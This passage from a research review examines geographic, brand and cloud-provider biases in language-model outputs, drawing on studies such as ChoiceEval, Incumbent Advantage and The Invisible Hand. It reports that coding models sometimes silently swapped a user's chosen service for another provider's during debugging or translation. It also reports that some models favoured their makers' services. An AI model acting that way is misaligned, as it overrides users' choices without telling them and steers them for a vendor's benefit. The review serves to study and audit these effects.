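Whether this is unfair to small countries depends on whether countries or people should count equally. Suppose two countries share a language, and one has a million speakers while the other has 100 million. The curve puts the larger country 0.38 higher, so they might score 0.80 and 1.18. If countries should count equally, the smaller one is under-represented. If people should count equally, the larger one is, because it should appear 100 times as often but appears only about one and a half times as often. The two studies can therefore find different countries under-represented. The erasure score compares Pakistan and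 Nigeria with their very large populations, whereas LocQA compares Bolivia with Mexico as one country with another.

Mor-Lan and colleagues call the logarithmic pattern a structural property of training, but they didn't count how often each country appears in any training data. Larger countries are generally mentioned more, so population may be a proxy for how often a country appears in that data.

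### Rankings of places

A model may also mention a country readily and describe it badly. In *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to choose between pairs of places 20.3 million times. They used 311 comparisons, such as which country is safer, has better bread or has smellier people. They also asked about states, cities and neighbourhoods in a few countries.

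Comparing 197 countries on one question took 38,612 queries, since the team asked about every pair in both orders. If the model chose the same country both times, that country gained a point and the other lost one. If the answer changed with the order, the pair tied and neither score changed. About 16% of the country comparisons ended in a tie or a refusal, most often on insulting questions about people's looks or intelligence.

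France came top for bread, and countries in sub-Saharan Africa did poorly despite their own baking traditions. On "Where is smarter", every high-income country was in the top group, most African countries were in the lowest, and Chad came last. Kerche and colleagues sort the causes into five overlapping biases:

- **Availability:** some places have more text that is easy to collect, especially in English.
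- **Pattern:** the model repeats words that often occur together, such as a country's name and "smart".
- **Averaging:** many different accounts of a place collapse into one simple story.
- **Trope:** familiar clichés pass for facts.
- **Proxy:** something measurable, such as venture capital, stands in for something that isn't, such as entrepreneurial spirit.

Iran ranked top for poetry, even though the researchers believe the model saw little text in Persian and that Western coverage of Iran is mostly about politics. They suggest that a few strong links to poets such as Rumi and Hafez were enough. This would be a bias in what the model associates with Iran, not in how often Iran appears in the training data, so adding more text about Iran wouldn't necessarily change it.

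The typology is an interpretation of the maps. Kerche and colleagues call their discussion interpretive, and they didn't test the rankings statistically against other measures or have access to OpenAI's training data. The title of the University of Oxford's announcement, *New study finds ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026), is therefore too strong. Showing amplification would require comparing the rankings with the training data or with some measure of the inequalities themselves. The forced choice also matters, because the model had to name a country even where a chatbot would normally hedge.

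Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) stated their standard more clearly in an earlier study, *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*. They had five models rate 2,000 locations from 0.0 to 9.9 on the likability, attractiveness, morality, intelligence and work ethic of the residents, and argued that an unbiased model should give every place the same rating, rate at random or refuse. Instead, ratings tended to be higher where more infants survive, a sign of better living conditions, with rank correlations of up to 0.70.

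To compare models, the team calculated a bias score by multiplying this correlation by how much the ratings varied and by the square of the share of questions answered. Average scores ranged from 0.09 for Llama 2 70B to 0.54 for Google's Gemini Pro.

A model's visible ratings can hide a preference, however. GPT-4 Turbo's ratings of morality had a correlation of only 0.10 with infant survival. When Manvi and colleagues averaged all the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, the correlation was 0.55. The model nearly always gave similar ratings, but it tended to assign more probability to higher ratings for richer places.

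### Does a larger model help?

Findings on the effect of model size seem to conflict. Schwöbel and colleagues found that erasure barely changed between models with 117 million and 20 billion parameters, but Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, found that larger models were more geographically biased.

The two studies measured different things. Erasure concerns how often a model names a country, and even a small model can learn rough frequencies from its training text. A larger model can match those frequencies more closely, but this doesn't bring them closer to each country's share of the population. GPT-NeoX already had the same erasure score as its training data, so making it larger could change little.

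Godey and colleagues tested whether language models contain information about where places are. They put 39,504 place names into the prompt "Where is X in the world?" and recorded the numbers inside the model that represent each name. They then fitted a simple linear formula, called a probe, to predict latitude and longitude from those numbers. If the probe works on places it wasn't fitted to, the model must contain this information.

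Larger models did better on every continent, but their errors were more unequal. The team measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which depends on relative differences. Suppose the average error is 100 for one country and 200 for another, and a larger model reduces both by 60, to 40 and 140. The gap is still 100, but the second country's error is now three and a half times the first's instead of twice. A model can therefore be "more biased" by this measure even if its errors are smaller for every country.

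The errors were also smaller for places in countries mentioned more often in the Pile, although the correlation was mild and not statistically significant for the smallest model. A location's population did not correlate with the error, but Godey and colleagues found that countries with more people are mentioned more often, with a correlation of 0.52.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, offer a possible explanation for why gaps in knowledge can grow. They asked models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. Across 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, accuracy roughly followed

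quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ),

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic (a stand-in for exposure), and α, β and γ are fitted constants. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The formula accounted for 60% of the variation.

Making a model larger moves every topic the same distance along the curve, but the curve is steepest in the middle. Suppose that a common topic is always 2 units ahead of a rare one:

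| Model | Rare topic | Common topic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2% | 12% | 10 points |
| Medium | 27% | 73% | 46 points |
| Large | 88% | 98% | 10 points |

On this account, gaps widen while models learn the common material and narrow once they have also learned most of the rare material. Smith and colleagues tested references rather than places, so it is a conjecture that countries follow the same curve.

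Other recent results suggest that the gap hasn't narrowed for every kind of knowledge. *CultureForest* (2026), a benchmark on cultural norms, found that larger models scored better overall, but the gap between the countries or regions with the best and worst scores didn't shrink, and on questions of medium difficulty it widened. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict survey answers from different groups. Predictions improved with scale, but more slowly for groups under-represented in training data.

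In LocQA, larger models also defaulted to the United States more often, both before and after post-training. This may be partly because they know more, since a model can't answer a question in Indonesian with the US tax deadline unless it knows the deadline. Mor-Lan and colleagues then named the country in the prompt, as in "Locale: Mexico", to see whether the default would disappear. US answers made up a larger share of the more accurate models' remaining mistakes.

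## Brands in shopping and travel recommendations

A chatbot recommending running shoes has to name some brands and leave out others, whose makers may lose sales. *Global is Good, Local is Bad?* (Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim, 2024) was an early study of whether language models favour well-known companies. It compared global brands such as Nike with local ones such as Jmofs, a Nigerian shoe brand.

### Global and local brands

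The team gave four models fill-in-the-blank sentences about shoes, clothes, drinks and electronics. In some, the model chose a word to describe a given brand, such as "fashionable", "unfashionable" or "alright". In others, it chose a brand to fit a given word. The models tended to pair global brands with positive words and local brands with negative ones. The team measured this tendency with Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, where 0 means no relation. GPT-4o scored 0.19 when it chose the word and 0.42 when it chose the brand. The three smaller models scored between 0.04 and 0.49.

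Local brand names are rare in training text, which might explain the result. To test this, Kamruzzaman and colleagues removed the names, leaving only "global brand" or "local brand". GPT-4o's correlations rose from 0.14 and 0.06 to 0.39 and 0.57, so low exposure to particular names can't be the whole explanation. The models seem to have learned biased associations with the words "global" and "local" themselves. The sentences with names also included these words, as in "Nike (a global brand)", so they don't isolate the effect of the name.

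The preference often reversed when the model knew where the user lived, an influence marketing researchers call a country-of-origin effect. In a separate experiment, the user named a home country and asked whether to buy a global or a local brand at the same price. Across 193 countries, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral recommended the local brand 75% to 85% of the time, while Google's Gemma did so only 23% of the time. The recommendation also depended on the product. GPT-4o recommended local shoes, clothes and drinks for at least 98% of countries, but global electronics for 98%.

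In another experiment, researchers asked for gift ideas for two friends, one in a rich country and one in a poor country. GPT-4o suggested a luxury brand for 99% of the friends in rich countries and 2% of those in poor countries, although the prompt allowed the same choice for both.

### How the ChoiceEval audit works

Shoppers rarely ask a chatbot to choose between "a global brand" and "a local brand". Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, built an audit called ChoiceEval around more realistic questions. It has four steps:

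1. The team defined nine types of user from consumer research, such as budget-conscious buyers, people who care about health and people who want convenience.
2. GPT-4o adapted each type to ten topics, including hotel chains, laptops and weekend getaway cities. It then wrote 23 questions for each combination, for a total of 2,070, which the researchers checked.
3. The team put every question to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, starting a new chat each time.
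4. GPT-4o read each answer five times and listed its top five recommendations. The five names with the most votes became the final list, and a person merged duplicates such as "Paris" and "Paris, France".

A reviewer checked the lists for 15 questions per topic and agreed with all of them.

For each topic, the team took the name each model recommended most often and calculated its inclusion rate, the share of the 207 questions for which it made the top five. Tesla was the most recommended electric car brand for every model, with rates of 90.7% for Gemini, 92.2% for GPT-4o and 88.9% for DeepSeek. Samsung's rates for smartphones ranged from 91% to 100%. Marriott led among hotel chains, but its rates varied more, from 42.5% to 77.2%.

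These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how many brands a model could reasonably have recommended. If a model picked five brands at random, each would appear in half of its answers with ten to choose from, and in 83% with six. Samsung's rate is therefore less surprising if few phone makers are serious contenders. Tesla has many competitors, so a small pool of candidates is less likely to explain its rate.

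To compare regions, Rienecker and colleagues counted the recommendations for American, European and Asian names and calculated

ln((n₁ + 0.5) / (n₂ + 0.5)),

where n₁ and n₂ are the counts for two regions. Adding 0.5 to each count avoids dividing by zero. With 60 American hotel chains and 18 European ones, the log ratio would be ln(60.5/18.5), or about 1.18. The team did this for each user type and averaged the results. GPT-4o's average for hotel chains was 1.17. Raising e to that power gives 3.2, so GPT-4o recommended about three American chains for every European one.

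The next table shows other averages converted in the same way. Each figure is the number of American recommendations for every one from the other region.

| Topic and region | Gemini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars, Europe | 2.4 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Electric cars, Asia | 4.3 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Hotel chains, Europe | 5.1 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Hotel chains, Asia | 12.7 | 11.1 | 6.4 |
| Smartphones, Europe | 11.7 | 18.0 | 4.1 |
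| Smartphones, Asia | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Weekend cities, Europe | 47 | 5.5 | 0.4 |
| Weekend cities, Asia | 47 | 15 | 1.4 |

The models mostly favoured American names, but by widely varying amounts. The paper states that the ratios for Gemini and GPT-4o approach or exceed 7 to 1 in every comparison, but only 18 of the 32 ratios in its tables do.

DeepSeek favoured the United States less on average. About half of the difference between it and GPT-4o comes from recommendations of cities for a weekend trip, where DeepSeek recommended more European cities than American ones. But it recommended about 13 American universities for each European one, a higher ratio than either American model's.

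### What the ratios leave out

A log ratio of zero means that two regions received the same number of recommendations, which is a strange target for some products. Europe has few laptop makers, so any sensible list would contain more American brands. GPT-4o's log ratio for laptops was 4.96, or 143 American recommendations for each European one, but the size of that number mainly reflects the absence of European laptops. The researchers added 0.5 to each count, so about 71 American recommendations and no European ones would give the same ratio (71.5/0.5). If they had added 1 instead, those counts would give a ratio of about 72.

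The team also dropped any name that appeared in fewer than 5% of a topic's answers. This could hide a region with many names that each come up occasionally. For example, 20 European cities that each appeared in 4% of answers would all be dropped, while one American city that appeared in 30% would stay. Weekend cities are the topic most vulnerable to this problem, since Portland, the city GPT-4o named most often, appeared in only 28% of its answers.

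Rienecker and colleagues did compare some results with outside figures, but most of these comparisons are rough:

- **Universities:** The top ten of the QS World University Rankings had five European universities, four American and one Asian. The models' top tens were mostly American. This is the clearest mismatch, although the QS rankings themselves depend partly on reputation surveys.
- **Running shoes:** The ten largest companies by sales included four American, three European and three Asian firms. The list covers footwear companies in general, and counting companies gives the tenth-largest as much weight as the largest.
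- **Weekend cities:** Nine of GPT-4o's top ten were in the US, while eight of the ten cities with the most international visitors were in Asia. But people usually take weekend trips close to home, so international arrivals are a poor standard.
- **Hotel chains:** The paper names two large Asian groups that the models could have recommended but gives no market shares.

The researchers asked every question in English, from Sweden, in March 2025, and newer models have since replaced the three they tested. The questions usually didn't say where the user lived, so the models may have assumed an American user. For example, Gemini recommended Verizon in 88% of its answers about telecommunication services, although Verizon doesn't sell phone contracts to households in Sweden. Mor-Lan and colleagues found a similar default in questions about public rules and services.

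If the models assumed an American user, some omissions were reasonable. BYD, the Chinese company that sells the most electric vehicles in the world, didn't sell passenger cars in the United States at the time. A model that leaves out BYD could be favouring American companies or recommending cars that an American can buy. Repeating the questions with the user's country stated would help separate these explanations, and the country-of-origin experiment suggests that the answers would change.

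The audit also can't show that frequency in the training data caused the skew, because nobody measured that frequency. Rienecker and colleagues suggest that American, English-language text is the likely main cause, and that DeepSeek's smaller tilt may reflect different training data, but DeepSeek's post-training differs too. Mozafari and colleagues counted product mentions in a training corpus, but compared the counts with judgments of popularity, not with recommendations.

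### Changing only the name

Real companies differ in quality, price and availability, so a model could favour one for good reasons. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) avoided this problem in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* by swapping the names of 1,200 companies in otherwise identical sentences. Each sentence contained enough evidence to decide the right label. For instance, if a sentence reports that a company's product kept failing, a model should label the quality as poor whatever the company is called.

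Across 16 models, Western companies tended to get better labels than others, and defence and pharmaceutical companies tended to get worse ones. Larger models were more biased. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, reduced the bias.

Each company's score is its distance from the average company, in standard deviations. The scores show which companies gain from their names, but not how large the gain is. If changing the name moved a model's rating only between 0.899 and 0.901, some companies would still score a full standard deviation above the average. The tasks also involved classifying text, as a financial analyst's software might, rather than recommending products.

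In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products and asked them to recommend one. The products in each list had the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients, but one came from a real brand, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names. A model that ignored the names would have recommended the real brand about 10% of the time. The models recommended it in all 670 trials, in both English and Chinese.

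The real brand's advantage disappeared when the products differed clearly. In a comparison of two products, the models chose the real brand only 3% of the time when the invented one had better specifications. Chu and Hou estimated that the invented brand needed an average rating 0.075 stars higher, a price 7.3% lower or 1.6 times as many reviews to win half of the comparisons.

The 0.075-star advantage is an estimate based on a straight line between two tested results. With equal ratings, the invented brand won 6.0% of the time, and with 0.1 extra stars it won 64.3%, so the line crosses 50% at about 0.075. These pooled results combine models that differed widely. With 0.1 extra stars, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Gemini, but only 22% with Claude. Even with larger advantages, Claude never chose it more than 42.5% of the time.

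### How a brand can decide everything and explain 1.2%

In another experiment, Chu and Hou had the models rank ten products of high, medium or low quality. Differences in quality accounted for 82.4% of the variance in the rankings, position in the list for 6.5% and brand for only 1.2%. This seems to contradict the 670 wins, but the average ranks show how both results can be true (1 is the best place and 10 the worst):

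| Quality | Real brand | Invented brand |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Medium | 1.50 | 5.62 |
| Low | 9.61 | 9.98 |

A real brand raised a medium-quality product about four places but barely moved high- or low-quality products, because their specifications had already determined their rank. The average gain across the three quality levels was 1.5 places, while going from low to high quality raised a product almost nine. Variance depends on the squares of such differences, so the contrast in variance is even larger.

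The 1.2% figure therefore depends on the mix of products the researchers chose. If every product had been of medium quality, the brand would have explained far more of the variance. In the trials with identical specifications, only the names and the order could affect the choice. Chu and Hou describe the brand as a tiebreaker, which decides the choice between closely matched products but has no effect in most cases.

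Which result is more relevant depends on how people shop. Prices and ratings outweigh the brand name when a shopper gives a chatbot a list of products that includes them, but a model asked only for a good moisturiser has to rely on what it learned in training unless it searches the web. The ChoiceEval questions are of this second kind, which may help explain why the same names kept coming up.

CeraVe appears often in online text, and much of that text recommends it, whereas an invented brand has neither mentions nor a reputation. Chu and Hou acknowledge that their experiments measure the combined effect of mentions and reputation and can't separate the two. Researchers could try to separate them by training models on text that mentions an invented brand many times without praising it, much as Chan and colleagues changed how often countries appeared. They could also compare real brands with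 similar reputations but very different numbers of mentions.

The models may also avoid unfamiliar names. Chu and Hou argue against this because only a large advantage would overcome such a bias. But a mild bias could also act as a tiebreaker. This is plausible because EltaMD won every Chinese-language trial against invented brands, even though the models named it in at most 20% of their answers when Chu and Hou asked in Chinese for the five best sunscreen brands. So a brand can win without being one that a model often recommends, and the experiment provides little evidence about how a small but real company would do against a famous one.

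A smaller test with USB cables and batteries gave similar results. With the smallest rating advantage, the invented brands won 43% of comparisons against Anker cables and 67% against Duracell batteries. Chu and Hou suggest that Anker may have a stronger presence in training data, but they didn't count mentions of either brand.

### Raters who prefer the familiar

Post-training can also narrow the range of names a model offers, partly because human raters prefer familiar wording. Zhang and colleagues estimated the strength of this preference, α, at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model they used to measure familiarity.

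In their formula, the exponent that sharpens the base model's probabilities, 1 + α/β, also depends heavily on the drift penalty β. Suppose a base model is twice as likely to output one brand as an equally good rival. If α is 0.57 and β is 1, the exponent is 1.57, and training raises that ratio to about 3 to 1. If β is 0.1 instead, the exponent is 6.7, and the ratio rises to about 100 to 1.

Their remedy, Verbalized Sampling, changes only the prompt. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five, each with its probability. The idea is that a single request brings out the most typical answer, while a request for a set of answers with probabilities brings out more of the variety learned in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues measured diversity as 100% minus the average similarity between answers, and averaged the results across models:

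| Task | One answer | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized Sampling produced answers about 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one answer did. But asking for a plain list, without probabilities, gave more than half of that improvement for each task, and almost 90% of it for jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found even less benefit from the probabilities. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, the original Verbalized Sampling prompt reached 78% coverage, while a request for all possible answers reached 93%.

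The main experiments on Verbalized Sampling didn't include product recommendations. It might help less there because chatbots already tend to answer shopping questions with a list. A more varied list would also need a check on quality, since a less typical car seat, unlike a less typical joke, could be unsafe.

It's also uncertain how far the narrowing applies to brands. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reviews evidence that training on human preferences reduces variety, while the earlier stage of fine-tuning on example answers preserves it. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) shows that some models' outputs start out too varied, and that fine-tuning on examples can correct either too much or too little variety.

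*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) adds that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely changes its preference for predictable writing when it judges other texts. If the same holds for products, post-training would narrow the range of brands a model names unprompted more than the range it chooses from a list. This could also fit the lower bias that Elbouanani and colleagues found after instruction tuning, since their models classified sentences without having to generate names.

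### Assistants that search the web

Many assistants now search the web before answering, so their recommendations depend on the pages they find as well as on their training data. For *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the generated summaries above some search results) in September 2026. They asked each of 117 shopping questions from real conversations three times, using internet connections in the Netherlands.

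Answers to the same question often changed. The team scored each pair of lists by dividing the number of products in common by the number of distinct products across both lists. Two lists of five with two products in common would score 2/8, or 0.25. The average score for repeated questions was 0.18 for ChatGPT, 0.29 for Gemini and 0.42 for AI Overviews. These figures are somewhat too low, because the team counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

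This doesn't necessarily conflict with ChoiceEval, in which the ranking of laptop brands was almost identical across five runs. Those rankings combined the answers to 207 questions and counted brands, while the newer audit compared individual answers and counted products. A chatbot that recommended a different Samsung phone each time would therefore look inconsistent in the audit, even though the brand never changed.

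ChatGPT was also much more assertive. It stated a first-person preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of answers that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. Being the single "pick" probably helps a brand more than being listed among several options, so counting mentions may understate the brand's advantage.

The sources differed even more than the products. For the same question, ChatGPT and Gemini shared on average only 5.4% of their cited websites. ChatGPT most often cited the review sites TechRadar and Tom's Guide, while AI Overviews most often cited Reddit and YouTube. A skew toward certain brands could therefore come from what reviewers choose to test. The audit doesn't show whether this happened, because the team didn't compare the recommended brands with market shares or determine which pages influenced the answers.

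Researchers often test models through an API, the interface that developers use, instead of the website that consumers see. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same question to both within a second, the API and website versions of ChatGPT shared only 12.0% of their cited websites on average, and those of Gemini shared 14.8%. The model settings may also have differed, so the gap isn't necessarily due to the API. Results such as Chu and Hou's, which came from APIs without web search, may therefore not describe what shoppers see.

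Chu and Hou built a small retrieval system to see how searching might affect recommendations. It selected the product descriptions that were most similar in meaning to the user's request and passed only those to the model. It ranked the real brand 8.5th out of ten on average, because it didn't take fame into account. When the system passed five descriptions to the models and none contained special marketing claims, the real brand was never among them and the models never recommended it. When it passed all ten, the models recommended the real brand every time. Commercial search engines are far more complex and may favour well-known sites, so searching could weaken or strengthen a famous brand's advantage.

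### What would be fair to sellers and buyers

A small company that assistants never mention loses sales, which is an allocative harm. Buyers may also pay more or miss a product that would suit them better. Rienecker and colleagues worry that these effects could reinforce themselves. If recommendations lead people to buy and discuss the same brands, later models may learn from text that features those brands even more prominently.

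One could argue that fame is evidence of quality. A company that has sold skin cream for decades has survived complaints and competition, while a new company with the same average rating might have bought its reviews. Choosing the familiar name when ratings are equal may be sensible for an individual buyer, and many people would do so without a chatbot.

But a choice that is sensible for each buyer can shut out a newcomer. In the trials with identical products, nine of the ten brands received no recommendations, and a company in that position can't build the record that would make it a safe choice. Fame might justify recommending CeraVe, but it doesn't explain why a friend in a poor country should get a cheaper brand as a gift. To test the reply properly, researchers would need to check whether recommended products did better than omitted ones on an independent measure of quality, such as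 breakdown rates, and none of these studies did so.

Smaller companies can compete by improving their product descriptions, though this creates its own unfairness. Chu and Hou added an invented clinical trial to an unknown brand's description and left its specifications unchanged. The unknown brand then beat the real brand in 73% of comparisons, about what they would expect from a rating 0.17 stars higher.

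In lists of ten, a single unknown brand with such a claim reduced the real brand's share of recommendations from 100% to 19.8%. When all nine unknown brands made similar claims, the real brand's share was 93.8%. Unknown brands that kept plain descriptions while others made these claims received no recommendations in 1,414 trials. An honest small company could therefore lose to both a famous competitor and a dishonest one.

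European regulators may soon be able to examine some of this. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. According to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026), OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with additional duties, including assessing and reducing "systemic risks" from the service and its algorithms.

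*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that these duties also include independent audits and a public archive of advertisements. They apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has about 159 million users in the EU. It's unclear whether they also cover answers that don't involve a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", which OpenAI would then have to include in its risk assessment.

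These duties don't require an assistant to treat brands equally. Harm to buyers probably fits the law better than harm to sellers, since Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues list risks to consumer protection among those it covers. A separate law, the Digital Markets Act, deals more with competition between companies. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the Commission could eventually apply that law to ChatGPT too, but ChatGPT would first have to meet further thresholds.

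Access to data may be the most useful change for research. Approved researchers will be able to request internal data from OpenAI to study systemic risks, and others will have a right to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. Vermeulen and Lemoine also argue that the risk assessment can cover how OpenAI designs its model, including the training data. Counts of brand names in that data could supply the measure of exposure that all of these studies lack, but no one has yet tested whether the law would oblige OpenAI to provide them.

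## Cloud services and libraries in generated code

A model that writes a program often also chooses a supplier. A program that turns speech into text, for example, can call a paid service from Google, Amazon or Microsoft, or use a free library (a package of reusable code). In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested whether models favour certain suppliers. They got the idea when one of them asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a bug in a voice-control program. Gemini rewrote the program and replaced its free speech software with Google's paid service.

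### How the audit worked

The team collected 30 kinds of job that usually need an outside service, such as translation, payments and cloud hosting, and found at least five services for each. They wrote 17,014 prompts covering six tasks. In one task, the model had to write a new Python program. In the other five, it received a program that already used a particular service and had to debug it, translate it into Java, add tests, add a feature or remove useless code.

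The study tested seven models: two from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) and one each from Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash), Alibaba (Qwen-Plus), Meta (Llama 3.1 405B) and DeepSeek (V2.5). They produced 591,083 usable answers. A script identified providers by checking each program against a list of library names, keywords and web addresses, and GPT-4o labelled the programs that had no match. Two of the researchers checked 10,000 labels by hand and reported no errors.

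For new programs, the team measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when a model uses every provider equally. If a model divides its programs evenly among only k of n providers, the coefficient is 1 − k/n. The median was 0.80, which could mean that a model used one of five providers for every program, or that it used four of 20 equally. Because n includes every provider that any of the seven models used for that job, one model's score can rise when another model uses a provider that no other model did.

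Google's services appeared in more than 78% of the speech-recognition programs, and in 98.6% of those DeepSeek wrote. Google was also the most common first choice across all 30 jobs, partly because it offers services for 28 of them, compared with 20 for Amazon and 18 for Microsoft. In the 15 jobs that all three companies serve, most models favoured Amazon, while Gemini and Llama favoured Google. Google and Amazon together supplied the services for 35% to 51% of these programs, depending on the model, and Microsoft for less than 8%.

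The wording of the prompt may have affected these shares. It asked for "open-source services", a description that fits few commercial cloud products.

### Replacing what the user had chosen

When the prompt included a program, models replaced the service it used with another provider's in 11,582 cases, or 2.0% of the time. The rate was highest for Claude, at 3.9%, and lowest for DeepSeek and Llama, at 1.4%. Most replacements happened during debugging and translation. When models only had to add tests or a feature, the rate was 0.3%.

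Many of these changes brought little benefit to a commercial rival. Google was the most common replacement but accounted for only 14.9% of cases, and Amazon accounted for 2.1%. Models often switched to free Python libraries. Some changes during translation may have been sensible because the new tools work well with Java.

Microsoft's services were replaced most often, at 11.5% of cases, but this figure doesn't account for how many of the original programs used them. Replacement rates for individual providers do account for this. Models replaced the services of Vercel, a web-hosting company, in 16% of the programs that used them. They never replaced those of Twilio or MongoDB, although each appeared in more than 4,000 cases.

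Even a 2% rate of switching services matters if users don't notice. In a study of 50 people with research or programming experience, 87% of votes were for accepting answers in which the model had switched the service. After the researchers pointed out one such switch, 60% of participants said it undermined their right to choose.

### Does exposure explain the missing Azure code?

In the cloud-hosting programs, Amazon's services appeared more than 30% of the time and those of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, only 2%. Amazon's services therefore appeared at least 15 times as often, although its market share is only about 1.4 times Azure's (32% and 23%, in the figures Zhang, Zhai and colleagues cite). A provider with more customers should have more public code written for it, and so more exposure in training. On that reasoning, Azure should have appeared often too.

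Sharpening from a low temperature or post-training could explain part of the gap, but turning a ratio of 1.4 to 1 into 15 to 1 would take an exponent of about 8, which is very strong sharpening. If the training data contained four Amazon programs for every Azure program, an exponent of 2 would be enough.

Nobody knows the real ratio for these models, and market share is a poor guide to it. A bank can spend millions on Azure without publishing any code, while thousands of students post small Amazon projects online. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues also note that Microsoft's customers may prefer C#, whereas the test used Python. The result is therefore evidence against using market share to measure exposure, but it doesn't show whether exposure caused the skew.

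At least three explanations remain, and each suggests a different test:

| Possible cause | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Public Python code contains far more Amazon than Azure examples | Count both in an open training corpus, then see what a model trained on it chooses |
| Developers selected data that favoured Amazon | Train models on the text before and after selection |
| Post-training favoured Amazon | Give the same prompts to the base model and the finished assistant |

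In *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) counted how often calls to Amazon and Azure services appear in The Stack v2, a large open collection of code. But they used the counts to study errors, and their prompts already determined which provider to use, so the results don't show which provider a model would choose on its own.

There is also some causal evidence that exposure in training can change a model's choice of provider. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave models lists of interchangeable online tools, such as five weather services. They then trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens filled with descriptions of a single tool, and the model's bias towards that tool's provider grew. But the best predictor of a model's choice was how closely a tool's description matched the request, and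 none of the factors they tested fully explained the bias.

Azure's near-absence may also be specific to that test. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 newer models on 20 other jobs. The three models from companies with no services in the comparison (DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI) used Microsoft or OpenAI services in 26% to 29% of programs. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, because the figure combines the two companies, OpenAI is a strong candidate for some of the jobs, and a third of the prompts listed the available providers.

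### Models that favour their maker

Catal and colleagues used those three models as a baseline to test whether other models favour their makers' services. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google's services 18.8 percentage points more often than the baseline, and Amazon's Nova Pro chose Amazon's 12.2 points more often. Much of the public web is available to every model developer, so gaps this large suggest that data selection or post-training contributes.

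But another Amazon model, Nova-2 Lite, chose Amazon's services 13.8 points less often than the baseline, so the results don't suggest a consistent company policy. Catal and colleagues say their results aren't evidence of intent or of any particular cause.

The preference was stronger when models worked as coding agents, which use tools and write many files in sequence. Gemini 2.5 Flash's excess rose to 39.2 points. When it used Google in the first file of a project, it also chose Google's services 90.3% of the time in later files that did unrelated work. Baseline models that started comparable projects with Google chose it about half as often in later files.

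### Python and NumPy by default

Models also favour certain languages and libraries. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 525 Python tasks without naming a library. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries. The models used NumPy, a popular package for numerical work, especially often. In 35% to 45% of the tasks where a model used it, the reference solution did not. That doesn't necessarily make the model's solution worse, but some of these tasks needed only simple arithmetic.

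When the prompt didn't specify a language, the models used Python for 90% to 97% of standard programming problems. The researchers then described five projects for which they considered Python a poor choice, such as a trading platform that must react very quickly. Python was still the most-used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. No model ever used Rust, a language designed for speed and memory safety.

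The models seemed to recommend more suitable languages than the ones they used. When the team asked them to rank languages for the same projects, the top recommendation matched the language the model used most in only 7 of 40 cases. GPT-4o-mini, for example, ranked C++ first and Python fifth for the trading platform, but wrote it in Python every time. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues found a similar mismatch for cloud providers, where the models' rankings were significantly correlated with how often they used each provider in only 8.1% of comparisons.

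These mismatches make it unlikely that models default to familiar tools only because they lack information about alternatives. The mismatches may arise because advice and code come from different kinds of training text. Articles about trading systems may recommend C++, while most example programs in the training data are in Python.

Twist and colleagues suspect that model developers favour Python when they select data or during post-training, because Python only recently became the most-used language on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. But this assumes that a model's output reproduces the proportions in its data. If a model exaggerates the most common patterns in its data strongly enough, a modest lead for Python could become almost total dominance.

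### What coding agents install

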